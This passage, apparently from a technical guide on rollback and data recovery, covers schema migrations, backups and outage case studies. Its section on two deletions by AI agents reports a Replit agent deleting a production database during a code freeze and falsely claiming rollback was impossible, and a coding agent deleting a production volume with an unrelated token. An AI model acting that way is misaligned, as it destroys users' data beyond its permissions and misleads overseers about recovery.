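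The failures affected all or most users in 67% of cases, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of all kinds. About 63% of the failures occurred because two versions made incompatible assumptions about the format or meaning of data. Stored data accounted for 60% of these incompatibilities, and network messages for the other 40%. In another third of cases, the upgrade procedure interfered with normal operation. For example, HDFS gives a server 30 seconds to restart, but an upgrade usually takes longer, so a client marked an upgrading server as bad and stopped copying new data to it.

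Twenty of the 123 failures lost or corrupted data. In one, a new version of HDFS loaded a snapshot of the file system that an older version had saved without inodes, the records that identify each file. The new version loaded the files but left its inode table empty, then saved a new snapshot without inodes. It later failed to load that snapshot, and all the files were lost. Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of damage persists in storage, so rolling back to the old version can't easily repair it.

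Their findings also suggest that tests could catch most of these failures with little effort. More than 80% occurred in upgrades between consecutive major or minor versions, and none needed more than three machines to reproduce. Close to 90% occurred every time their conditions were met, without any special timing. For half, a system's existing stress test at default settings was enough to trigger the failure. Yet 63% of the failures reached released software. The researchers built a tool, DUPTester, that runs a system's existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems.

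Four of the eight systems already had some upgrade tests, but the share of their failures that reached released software was no smaller than in the other systems. In Cassandra the share was close to 80%. Developers had written the test traffic for these upgrades from scratch instead of reusing the much larger set of ordinary tests. The choice of traffic therefore limits which failures an upgrade-downgrade test can catch.

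Reviewers reproduced the study's results, according to sysartifacts' *Artifact Review Summary*. The sample covers upgrades, so it gives no rate of failed rollbacks, although the same incompatibilities can arise in either direction. Zhang and colleagues also note that users who escaped a failure by downgrading may never have reported it, so the sample may be missing some cases in which a rollback worked. Such incompatibilities remain a problem, and *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents another tool for detecting incompatible data formats during upgrades of storage systems.

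### What a rollback loses after a schema change

Developers usually change a schema with a migration, a script that alters the live database. To roll back after a migration, a team can restore the old code and leave the new schema in place, or it can reverse the schema as well. The table sorts common operations by how much data reversing the schema loses, from least to most.

| Operation | Old code on the new schema | Lost if the schema goes back too |
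|---|---|---|
| Rename a column | Fails when it asks for the old name | Nothing |
| Add a column | Usually works and ignores the column | Values written to the new column |
| Change a column's type | May work until it meets a value it can't handle | Values that don't fit the old type, and any detail the conversion removed |
| Split a table | Fails, or misses data in the new table | Data written only to the new table |
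| Drop a column | Fails if it uses the column | Everything the column held |

Losing data and breaking the old code are separate risks. A rename loses no data, but it is dangerous during a rolling update because it breaks every server that still uses the old name. An added column is the easiest case if it is optional or has a default value, because the team can roll back the code and leave the column in place. If the column is required and has no default, the old code can't save new rows because it doesn't supply a value.

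Many migration tools let developers write a "down" migration, a second script meant to reverse the first. If the first script drops the column `title` from a table of users, the down script adds a `title` column of the same type. This restores the schema but leaves the column empty in every row, because the database discarded the values when it dropped the column, and the down script contains only the column's name and type. Unless somebody saved a copy of the values first, developers would have to restore them from a backup.

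The empty column can be more misleading than a missing one. The old program fails visibly if the column is missing, but if the column is empty, the program may run without errors and show every user without a title. A team that watches only the error rate would then conclude that the rollback had worked.

Down migrations also fail because teams often write them during an incident. Xata's *Zero-downtime, reversible* warns that rolling back typically means writing another migration and that "under pressure, this goes wrong." Xata has an interest in making this point because it makes a tool that removes the need for such scripts, but Hilton makes the same argument about hurried patches.

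### Moving a column step by step

Expand and contract avoids most of these losses by keeping the old structure until nothing depends on it. The simpler alternative, according to Xata's *Schema changes and the power of expand-contract with pgroll*, is to stop the application, add the new column, copy the data and start the updated application. This prevents old and new versions from running at the same time, but it causes downtime. It also doesn't make a later rollback safer, because after the restart the application stores new data only where the new code puts it.

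A hypothetical online shop takes 50,000 orders a day and keeps each delivery address in a column of its `orders` table. It wants to move the addresses to a new table, `deliveries`, with one row per order. Version 1 of the program reads and writes only the old column. The move takes six steps.

| Step | State of the data | Rollback available |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the empty table `deliveries` | All addresses are in `orders` | Drop the empty table; nothing is lost |
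| 2. Deploy version 2, which writes to both places and reads `orders` | `orders` is complete; `deliveries` has only recent addresses | Version 1; nothing is lost |
| 3. Backfill the older addresses into `deliveries` | Both are complete | Version 1; nothing is lost |
| 4. Deploy version 3, which writes to both and reads `deliveries` | Both are complete | Version 2 or 1; nothing is lost |
| 5. Deploy version 4, which writes only to `deliveries` (**point of no return**) | `deliveries` is complete; `orders` lacks new addresses | Version 3 only; versions 1 and 2 would miss every new address |
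| 6. Drop the old column | All addresses are in `deliveries` | Version 4 is the oldest version that still works |

Steps 1 to 3 expand the schema, and steps 5 and 6 contract it. The backfill can begin only when every server runs version 2, because a version 1 server would keep updating addresses only in the old column. The backfill must not overwrite a recent address with an older one. On a large table, developers copy the rows in small batches so that customers don't notice. GitLab's *Migration style guide* assigns work that takes more than ten minutes to background migrations, where each query must take less than a second.

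Before step 4, the team should compare the two places and correct any differences. It can also put the change in where the code reads addresses behind a feature flag, which AWS's *Implement change* lists among its patterns for reducing deployment risk. If the team returns to version 1 at any stage, `deliveries` stops receiving addresses, and the team has to repeat the backfill before trying again.

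The point of no return is step 5, when new addresses stop reaching the old column, even though the column isn't removed until step 6. After step 5, the column becomes increasingly out of date. The long bake period therefore belongs before step 5, while version 3 is reading the new table and the old column is still current. The team also has to make the old column optional before step 5, or the database will reject every new order for lack of an address.

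The wait between steps 5 and 6 can be shorter. The team only needs enough time to confirm that no report or forgotten program still uses the old column and that they won't need version 3 again. Version 3 writes to that column, so it fails once the column is gone.

Writing to both places is the part that a hurried team might leave out. Suppose the shop copies all the old addresses and then goes directly from version 1 to version 4. Three days later it finds a serious bug and rolls back to version 1. In that time the new code has written

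3 × 50,000 = 150,000

rows to `deliveries`, and version 1 doesn't read that table. The program runs normally, but 150,000 orders have no delivery address. The addresses still exist, so the team could copy them back into the old column, but it would have to write and test that script during an incident. Fixing version 4 might well be quicker.

If version 3 were in production instead, no addresses would be missing. Dual writing adds one write per order, or about one every 1.7 seconds at 50,000 orders a day. It also requires more code and two more deployments, and developers have to make sure that a write can't succeed in one place and fail in the other.

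### Tools that keep a schema change reversible

Some database tools now automate much of this work. They differ mainly in how long they keep the old structure up to date.

Xata's *pgroll* is an open-source tool for the PostgreSQL database that makes the old and new schemas available at once. Programs connect to views, virtual tables that present the stored data in a chosen structure. Old programs use the old view and new programs use the new one. When a migration would break a column's old structure, pgroll adds a new column beside it and fills it from the old one. It then installs triggers, small procedures that run at every write, to copy changes between the two columns, so developers don't have to write that code themselves.

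Until the operator completes the migration, one command removes the new schema and leaves the old one as it was. Completing the migration deletes the old columns and tables, so it cannot be rolled back afterward. An operator can therefore leave a migration open for a bake period of several days, although the triggers add work to every write in the meantime.

Xata advertises these rollbacks as free of data loss, but that is true only of data that has a place in the old schema. If the migration adds a new table, rolling it back removes the table and anything customers have stored there. A trigger also can't copy a value into an old column that has no room for it.

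PlanetScale, a database hosting company, introduced a schema revert on 24 March 2022, according to its *Revert a schema change* (2022). The revert builds on how PlanetScale changes a schema. The system creates an empty copy of the table, called a shadow table, and makes the change there. It then copies the rows across while applying new writes. When the two tables match, it briefly holds incoming writes and swaps the tables, so that the shadow table becomes the live one.

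Other tools stop at this point. Guevara and Noach explain in *Behind the scenes* that PlanetScale keeps the old table and continues to apply new writes to it. A revert then needs only a second swap, with no long copy. In their example, a migration drops the column `title` from a table of users. A revert brings the column back with its old contents, which a down migration could not restore. Users who joined after the migration have no title, because the column did not exist when their rows were added. Guevara and Noach suggest cleaning up these rows after the revert.

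According to PlanetScale's current documentation, *Deploy requests*, users can revert a schema change for 30 minutes, after which it becomes permanent. Reverting discards anything written to a column or table that the migration added, and it may be impossible if new data doesn't fit the old schema. For example, if a migration lengthens a text column from 10 characters to 50 and a customer then saves 30 characters, the revert may fail because cutting the text to 10 would damage it. A revert can also fail after a migration that allows larger numbers, permits empty values or removes a rule against duplicates. Users cannot revert PlanetScale's faster "instant" schema changes.

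PlanetScale's thirty-minute revert window is long enough to catch a program that crashes because a column is gone. It is far too short to catch a fault in a nightly report, and much shorter than the few days Amazon usually waits. The revert is therefore a good safeguard against an obvious mistake, but it can't replace the wait before an irreversible step.

Vitess, the open-source system on which PlanetScale runs, allows a longer window of 24 hours after a migration completes, according to *Revertible migrations*. However, operators can revert only the most recent successful migration on each table, so once a second migration on the same table succeeds, they can no longer revert the first. They can also prepare a revert in advance. In an example from Vitess' *Advanced usage*, a migration takes five hours to drop an index, a structure that speeds up searches. As soon as it finishes, the operator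 starts a revert but holds off on completing it.

### TSB's move with no way back

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, made a change in 2018 that it could not undo. It had been running on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group, and its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a version of Sabadell's platform. Banks also call such a move a migration, although it replaces far more than a schema. TSB moved most of its data and services over the weekend of 20 to 22 April.

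The data arrived successfully, but the services built on it did not work properly. Customers had trouble with online, mobile and telephone banking, and all 550 branches suffered disruption. Two regulators later investigated, including the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks. The PRA wrote in its *Final Notice* (2022) that a plan for rolling back "was not possible for TSB in these circumstances."

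Two things prevented TSB from returning to its old systems, one contractual and one technical. Under its contract, TSB had the right to a copy of the Lloyds systems that another company could run for it, and could otherwise have kept that option until 31 March 2019. To migrate, it had to give Lloyds notice and surrender that right, and the board approved the notice on 10 April. Then, after the data moved, TSB had very little time to stop the old platform from being disabled. Even with the old platform still running, TSB would have faced the same problem as the shop, because any payments made since the move would have existed only on the new system.

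The board had known of the danger for more than two years. Minutes from December 2015 record that TSB must not give up its option and then find the migration unworkable, leaving it without systems. The bank nevertheless chose to move nearly everything at once. Its reasons included the cost of moving in stages, the difficulty of moving between platforms run by different companies, and a belief that Lloyds would resist. It also thought that a staged move would stop customers with several products from seeing them together. The obstacles were real, since to expand and contract, TSB would have had to record every transaction on both platforms, one of which belonged to another bank.

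A change that can't be rolled back needs better testing and better plans for failure, and both regulators found TSB's lacking. TSB had planned to test its two new data centres working together, as they would in production. Weeks before the move, its technical staff agreed to test only one, without documenting the decision or referring it to the committee responsible. After the move, errors in how the two centres worked together cut customers off from online and mobile banking. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, concluded in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the omitted test would probably have found the problem.

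The plans for failure assumed that the bank would resolve incidents within a few days, and its written procedures covered only the first 48 hours. Many of the faults took weeks to fix. Since TSB could not return to the old platform, it depended on Sabadell's technology subsidiary to repair the new one while customers were using it.

TSB did not return to normal operation until 10 December 2018, more than seven months after the move. By April 2019 it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators fined it a combined £48.65 million.

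Computer Weekly quoted IBM's account of a similar project, in which a financial organisation moved to a new core banking platform. The team made several trial migrations, rolled each one back and fixed the faults it had found. It then opened the platform to members of a special programme, followed by staff and selected groups of customers, before launching it to new customers and moving the existing ones. The final move may have been as hard to reverse as TSB's, but the team had already found many of the faults while it could still roll back.

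## Recovering deleted data

A deletion removes the stored data, and no command can reconstruct it afterwards without another copy. Recovery is limited to what that copy contains, so if the copy is a day old, the last day's data is lost.

### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is how much recent data the operator loses, expressed as the time between the last usable copy and the failure. The recovery time is how long restoring the data takes.

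Suppose the online shop with 50,000 orders a day backs up its database only at 01:00, and someone deletes the database at 17:00. The newest copy is 16 hours old. If orders arrive evenly through the day, the shop loses

50,000 × 16/24 ≈ 33,000 orders.

With hourly backups it would lose about 2,100 at worst.

For the recovery time, suppose the database holds 500 GB and the shop can copy 200 GB an hour from its backup store. Staff need half an hour to find the right backup and an hour to check the result, so the recovery takes

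0.5 + 500/200 + 1 = 4 hours.

The shop reopens at 21:00, having missed about 8,300 more orders. Improving one number does not necessarily improve the other. An hourly backup would take just as long to copy, and a faster connection would not recover any of the 33,000 orders.

### Four ways to keep a copy

The table lists the usual recovery methods, from fastest to slowest. The undo windows are for Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. Most come from Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, and the one for delayed deletion comes from Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The storage figures are for the shop's 500 GB database, assuming that 10 GB changes each day and ignoring compression.

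| Method | Undo window | What it misses | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | 48 hours | Data that someone overwrites or wipes | 500 GB for two days after a deletion |
| Snapshots | 6 days for daily ones, about 3 months for monthly ones | Changes since the last snapshot; loss of the whole disk | About 60 GB for six daily snapshots |
| Point-in-time recovery | About 4 weeks | Anything before the first full backup; loss of the whole project | 2,000 GB for four full backups, plus daily changes and the log |
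| Independent daily backups | As long as the owner keeps them | Changes since the last backup | 15,000 GB for 30 copies |

Delayed deletion, or soft deletion, hides data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Undoing the deletion is quick because the data has not moved. STRATUS, a research system in which AI agents repair cloud services, similarly replaces deletion with a move to a backup volume. Delayed deletion protects only against operations that the system treats as deletions. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) is a May 2026 request for help from a Railway customer who had accidentally replaced a database volume, the virtual disk that holds the data. The reply on Railway's forum explained that Railway's 48-hour waiting period applies to a deleted volume but not to one the customer has wiped.

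A snapshot records the state of a disk at one moment. Railway's snapshots are copy-on-write, so the system stores a separate version only of the parts that change later. Six daily snapshots of the shop's database therefore need about 60 GB, compared with 3,000 GB for six full copies. According to Railway's *Backups*, restoring one takes a few seconds to a few minutes. However, such snapshots depend on the same disk as the live data, and Railway warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

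Point-in-time recovery uses the write-ahead log, in which a database records each change before applying it. The operator restores a full backup from before the damage, then replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as the minute before someone dropped a table. This can reduce data loss to almost nothing if the operator knows when the damage began. Replaying the log takes time, and someone must have turned the feature on in advance, because recovery can reach back only to the first full backup made after that. According to Tiger Data's *Back up and recover services*, the database company's enterprise customers can choose a recovery window of up to 180 days, much longer than Railway's.

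An independent backup is a full copy stored where a mistake in the main system can't affect it, such as in an account with another provider. It is slow to restore and usually the most expensive to keep. At Railway's storage price of $0.015 per GB per month, the 30 copies in the table would cost $225 a month, compared with $30 for the four full backups used in point-in-time recovery. Compression would lower both figures, and the shop could keep fewer of the older copies.

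Railway's guide recommends independent copies because nothing else survives the deletion of a whole project. But its instructions put the copies in a storage bucket inside the same project, so deleting the project would apparently delete them too. The guide also mentions using a store outside Railway, which is safer.

### Duties to erase personal data

Backups also preserve data that a company may be obliged to destroy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, a customer's record can remain in them for 30 days after it is deleted from the live database. Extending this undo window also delays the final erasure, so a 180-day window can keep the record in backups for about half a year.

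Removing one person's data from every old backup is rarely practical. Atlassian, which makes software that teams use to plan and track their work, keeps immutable backups for 30 days (Atlassian, 2022), so a record erased from its live system presumably remains in those backups until they expire. A company could instead encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request. This would make the data unreadable in every backup at once, but nobody could recover it if the request was a mistake.

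Restoring a backup can also bring back personal data that the company has already erased on request. To prevent this, the company needs to keep a list of completed erasure requests outside the backup and apply them again after a restore. It also needs a command that deletes data permanently, which somebody may run by mistake.

### GitLab's untested backups

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was repairing the standby copy of the company's main database. The repair required an empty data directory on the standby server, but the engineer ran the deletion on the main server. The engineer stopped it within a second or two of noticing, but about 300 GB was already gone.

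GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the copies that should have helped did not. The repair had already emptied the standby. The storage bucket for daily backups was also empty, because the backup program was meant for an older version of the database and stopped with an error every time. The program emailed the errors, but the receiving server rejected the messages because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had disk snapshots for other servers but had not enabled them for the database, because it assumed that the other backups were sufficient.

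GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy made for another purpose. It took a snapshot of the database every 24 hours to load into its test environment, and the latest scheduled one was almost a day old. By luck, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot about six hours before the deletion to test something with fresh data, so GitLab lost about six hours of changes instead of almost 24. It estimated that it lost 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

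The makeshift backup also slowed the recovery. The test environment used cheap, slow disks, and copying the data back at about 60 megabits per second took around 18 hours.

GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. A restore drill would have exposed the empty bucket. In the drill Railway recommends, an operator loads the latest backup into a scratch database, compares its row counts with the live one and checks some recent rows. The operator also records how long the restore took and how old the backup was, which gives a measured recovery time and recovery point. After the incident, GitLab began taking hourly snapshots and planned automated restore tests.

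### Atlassian's slow restoration

Atlassian had working backups in April 2022, but some customers still waited up to 14 days for their data. The company wanted to remove an old application from customers' sites, each of which holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses. One team gave another a list of site identifiers instead of application identifiers. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier without a warning, so between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April a script deleted 883 entire sites belonging to 775 customers.

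The usual checks had not caught the error. Reviewers checked which interface the script called, but not the identifiers. A test could not have revealed the problem because those identifiers did not exist in the test environment. An earlier run on 30 sites had succeeded with a correct list. Monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard deletion process. The first report came from a customer at 07:46.

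The duty to erase data may have played a part. In an early explanation quoted by TechRadar (2022), Atlassian wrote that the script had a recoverable mode for everyday work and a permanent mode for compliance, and that someone had run it in the wrong mode and with the wrong list.

Atlassian regularly restored data for single customers but had never automated doing so for hundreds at once. Each of its databases held data from many customers, most of whom were still working, so engineers could not return a whole database to its state before the deletion. They had to extract each affected customer's data from the backups and put it back into the shared databases.

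Atlassian's first method created a new site for each deleted one and took about 70 steps. Each new site had a new identifier, so engineers had to update the many other records and outside applications that still referred to the old one. A batch of sites took about 48 hours, and at that rate the whole recovery would have taken three weeks. On 9 April engineers proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers instead. This removed over half of the earlier steps and allowed more of the work to run in parallel. The new method took about 12 hours to restore a site, and Atlassian used it for 771 of the 883 sites.

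The deletion also removed site administrators' contact details. Many customers could not report the problem through the normal support form because it required a valid site address.

Atlassian beat its one-hour recovery point target for most customers, restoring their data as it was five minutes before the deletion. For 57 customers, engineers working by hand first used older copies of some databases, and the company later recovered the rest of that data. But it missed its recovery time target. A drill that restores one customer gives little idea of how long it takes to restore hundreds.

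Atlassian then blocked bulk deletions of sites and promised to make all deletions soft. Staff would have to test restoring the data before running a deletion in production. By November, Atlassian (2022) had reduced the number of services that could delete data and was preparing to add a delay before whole sites were deleted.

### UniSuper's copies outside the deleted system

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computing environment in May 2024 because of a mistake its provider had made a year earlier. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff left one field blank when they set up a private cloud for the fund. The system defaulted to a one-year term and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent notices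 only for deletions that customers had requested.

The fund had duplicated its systems in two places to protect against outages. The deletion removed both, as UniSuper (2024) explained in a joint statement with Google. Such duplicates help when a building loses power, but they don't protect against a command that applies to the whole subscription.

The statement credited backups with another provider with minimising data loss and significantly improving the restoration, and this became the best-known lesson of the incident. Google later wrote that backups in its own storage service, in the same region, had also survived and been instrumental in the recovery. iTnews' *APRA presses banks, funds to check backup storage and deletion controls* reports that both companies later emphasised the role of Google's copies. The accounts do not show how much of the data came from each place. The surviving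 copies were all outside the private cloud, so its deletion did not affect them. The copy with another provider would also have survived the loss of UniSuper's entire Google account.

A few weeks later, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and pension funds, wrote to the firms it regulates without naming UniSuper. It told them that no single person or account should be able to modify or delete both the live data and its backups.

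UniSuper fully restored its systems within 14 days. In its review of the outage, UniSuper (2025) reported that no member data had been lost.

### Two deletions by AI agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent on the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. In posts reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin wrote that he had been assured a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone. He then reported that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work."

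Fortune (2025) also reports that the agent said a rollback would not work and that Lemkin recovered the data, although it describes the recovery as manual. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that rollback was impossible, which Lemkin's later post contradicts. The same article reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups.

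Replit's documentation could have settled the question. The Stack (2025) quotes a passage describing a rollback that returns an application and its database to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything after that point. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding his data, a later rollback would have removed that week's work. After a deletion, the owner should check the recovery options with the provider before rebuilding anything, and not rely on an agent's description of them.

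Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also worked on its rollback system and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The second case began on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. The next day, its founder described what had happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it permitted every other operation too. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

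Crane wrote that the volume's backups had disappeared with it and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. He restored service from that copy and spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

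Railway's statement matches most of this but differs on the backups. Abdelwahab confirmed that the call deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly. He wrote that the deletion also spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in the user interface, which leaves open whether the data in them was gone. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the company used for the recovery. After the call, PocketOS could not reach any recent copy by itself.

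Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full." Abdelwahab also wrote that the customer had all its data back. The deletion resulted in an outage of about three days, though it had looked like a loss of three months' data.

Other customers could not count on the same result. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the same call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. It isn't clear why the two cases ended differently. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through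 its programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups.

An agent with a similar token could still delete a volume, but its owner would now have two days to notice. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion. The Australian regulator's rule about separate permissions would have protected the backups even if the agent had deleted the live data.

### Restoring without losing newer data

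Like any data rollback, restoring an old copy over a live database discards any data written since that copy was made. Suppose a faulty program at the online shop deletes 2,000 orders at 10:00, and staff notice at 13:00. Customers have placed about 6,250 new orders since the deletion. If the shop restores the whole database to its state at 09:59, it recovers the 2,000 orders but loses the 6,250 new ones.

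The shop should instead restore the old copy as a second database and copy only the missing orders back into the live one. Railway's point-in-time recovery by default creates a new database while the original continues to serve users. According to Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), the company added a recovery command in September that both people and AI agents can use, and it also leaves the original database in place.

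Staff then have to decide which differences between the two databases are damage. An order that exists only in the old copy may be one the program deleted, or one a customer has since asked the shop to erase. Staff can tell which from the program's log if it lists the orders it removed. If the program also changed some delivery addresses and a customer has corrected one since, the customer's version should stay. Totals such as stock levels need recalculating, because copying back the figure from 09:59 would ignore everything the shop has sold since.

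If the live database no longer exists, operators start from the old copy and add later data from other sources. GitLab recreated some lost projects from their code repositories, but without their issues and other associated records. It also had to recover webhooks, the settings for notifying other programs of events, because its test environment removed them from each copy. Engineers loaded the original snapshot into a separate database and copied the webhooks from it. Atlassian updated some of its secondary data by replaying recorded events. When UniSuper's members could log in again, their balances did not yet include some recent transactions. UniSuper (2024) told them on 13 May that staff were still processing these.

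An old copy can also conflict with data in systems that nobody restored. After PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, its newest customers no longer had accounts in its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. GitLab's restored database would have resumed assigning identification numbers from where it had been six hours earlier. A new project could then have received a lost project's number, and old links to the lost project might have led to the new one. To prevent this, GitLab advanced all its counters by 100,000 before reopening.

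Merging recovered data with a restored copy becomes harder the longer people work on that copy. By the time Railway recovered the PocketOS database, PocketOS's customers had been using the three-month-old version over the weekend, so there were two sets of records, one complete up to Friday and the other containing whatever customers had entered since. An operator who expects to recover a better copy can avoid this by keeping the service closed or read-only, though this makes the outage longer. GitHub made a similar choice in 2018 when it put preserving data ahead of a quick recovery.

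Operators should also keep the damaged database until they have checked the restored one. When a customer restores a snapshot, Railway disconnects the previous volume but retains it, so the restore is reversible. According to Railway's guide, the restore removes any snapshots newer than the one restored, but according to its reference page, they remain on the old volume. A customer who might need a newer snapshot should therefore make an independent copy of the database before restoring an older snapshot.

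## Machines that cannot receive the rollback

To roll back an update, operators send each machine the earlier version or an instruction to return to it, and the machine has to be running and connected to act on it. A machine that crashes during startup or has lost its network can't receive the rollback, even if the operators found the right version within minutes. Somebody then has to repair the machine in person or reach it by another route.

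### A file withdrawn after 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs a "sensor" on customers' computers to detect attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

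In 2024 CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out new detection rules separately, in configuration files called channel files, without stages and without giving customers that choice.

The failure of 19 July 2024 began with a sensor version released that February, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). This version introduced a new type of rule to detect the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the first rules of this type, and the rules in CrowdStrike's automated tests, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it.

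On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more such rules in a new version of Channel File 291, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release passed both because it also expected 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the sensor had a list of only 20 memory addresses and tried to use a 21st. The data past the end of the list was not a valid address, and Windows crashed when the driver tried to read from it. A check of the list's length would have prevented this error, which is called an out-of-bounds read.

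According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the bad file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet crashed, including those that first connected after it. The sensor saves channel files to disk, so a computer that had crashed still had the bad file when it restarted. The driver loaded early, read the file and crashed Windows again, usually before the sensor could download the replacement. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls these repeated crashes reboot loops.

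Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

### Repairing 10,000 machines by hand

To break the loop, a technician had to start the computer without loading the driver, using either Windows safe mode, which loads only essential drivers, or the recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs. The technician could then delete the bad copy of Channel File 291 and restart normally. The repair was simple, but TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* notes that somebody had to do it on every computer unless the organisation's administrators could automate it.

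Disk encryption often added a step. Many companies protect their computers with BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, and a technician working from the recovery environment may need a 48-digit recovery key, different for each disk, to reach the files. If a company kept its keys on a server that had also crashed, it had to repair that server first. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported a possible workaround a few days into the outage.

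Suppose a company has 10,000 crashed machines and each takes 15 minutes to repair. The work comes to

10,000 × 15/60 = 2,500 hours,

or about 31 hours for 80 technicians who never take a break. In eight-hour shifts it would take them almost four days. If finding and typing the recovery key adds five minutes per machine, the total rises to about 3,300 hours. None of this includes travel to branch offices or phone calls with employees at home.

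In the break-even calculation, the rollback time r did not depend on how many machines a service had. Here it grows with the number of crashed machines and depends on how many people can work on them. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by withdrawing the file sooner, but after 05:27 the length of each outage depended mostly on the customer's own staff.

Some cloud servers were easier to repair because an operator could attach a broken server's virtual disk to a working server and delete the file there. Microsoft said CrowdStrike had helped it develop a fix that would work at scale on Azure, its cloud service.

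CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) tracked the recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update. More than 97% were online by the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the release. The count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the second figure is close to a full recovery. The first figure overstates the recovery of the crashed machines because it includes computers that never crashed. If half of all sensors had crashed, for example, 3% offline would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were still waiting for repair.

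### Facebook loses its way in

In CrowdStrike's case, technicians could still walk up to the machines and log in. When Facebook's service failed on 4 October 2021, its engineers also lost their access to the data centres.

Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity took down every connection instead. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands and blocks dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

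A safeguard then made things worse. The DNS servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook run at its smaller sites. If these servers can't reach the data centres, they stop advertising their own addresses, because losing contact normally means the site has a fault and users should go to another one. This time all the sites lost contact at once, so all their DNS servers stopped advertising their addresses. The servers were still working, but nobody could reach them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* compared the view from outside to someone pulling the cables from the data centres.

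The engineers had to restore the backbone connections, but they normally reached the data centres over the same network. Many of their diagnostic tools depended on DNS and had stopped working. Facebook's out-of-band access, a separate route meant for such emergencies, was also down, so the company sent engineers to the data centres. The buildings were hard to enter, and Facebook had designed the routers to be hard to modify even with physical access. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, put the outage at more than seven hours, while other accounts put it at about six.

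Facebook argued that better security every day was worth a slower recovery. That is reasonable if such outages are as rare as it hopes, but it justifies only the protections on the buildings and routers, not the failure of the emergency route. Facebook's drills helped once the backbone was back. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded equipment and caused new crashes. Engineers had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone, but they had practised bringing a data centre or a whole region back from simulated failures, so they knew how to raise the load gradually.

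### Datadog's machines go offline together

Datadog, which monitors other companies' computer systems, ran its service in separate regions on three cloud providers so that one failure could not bring down everything. It normally released changes one region at a time, waiting a week to a month between steps, and automatically rolled back unsuccessful changes.

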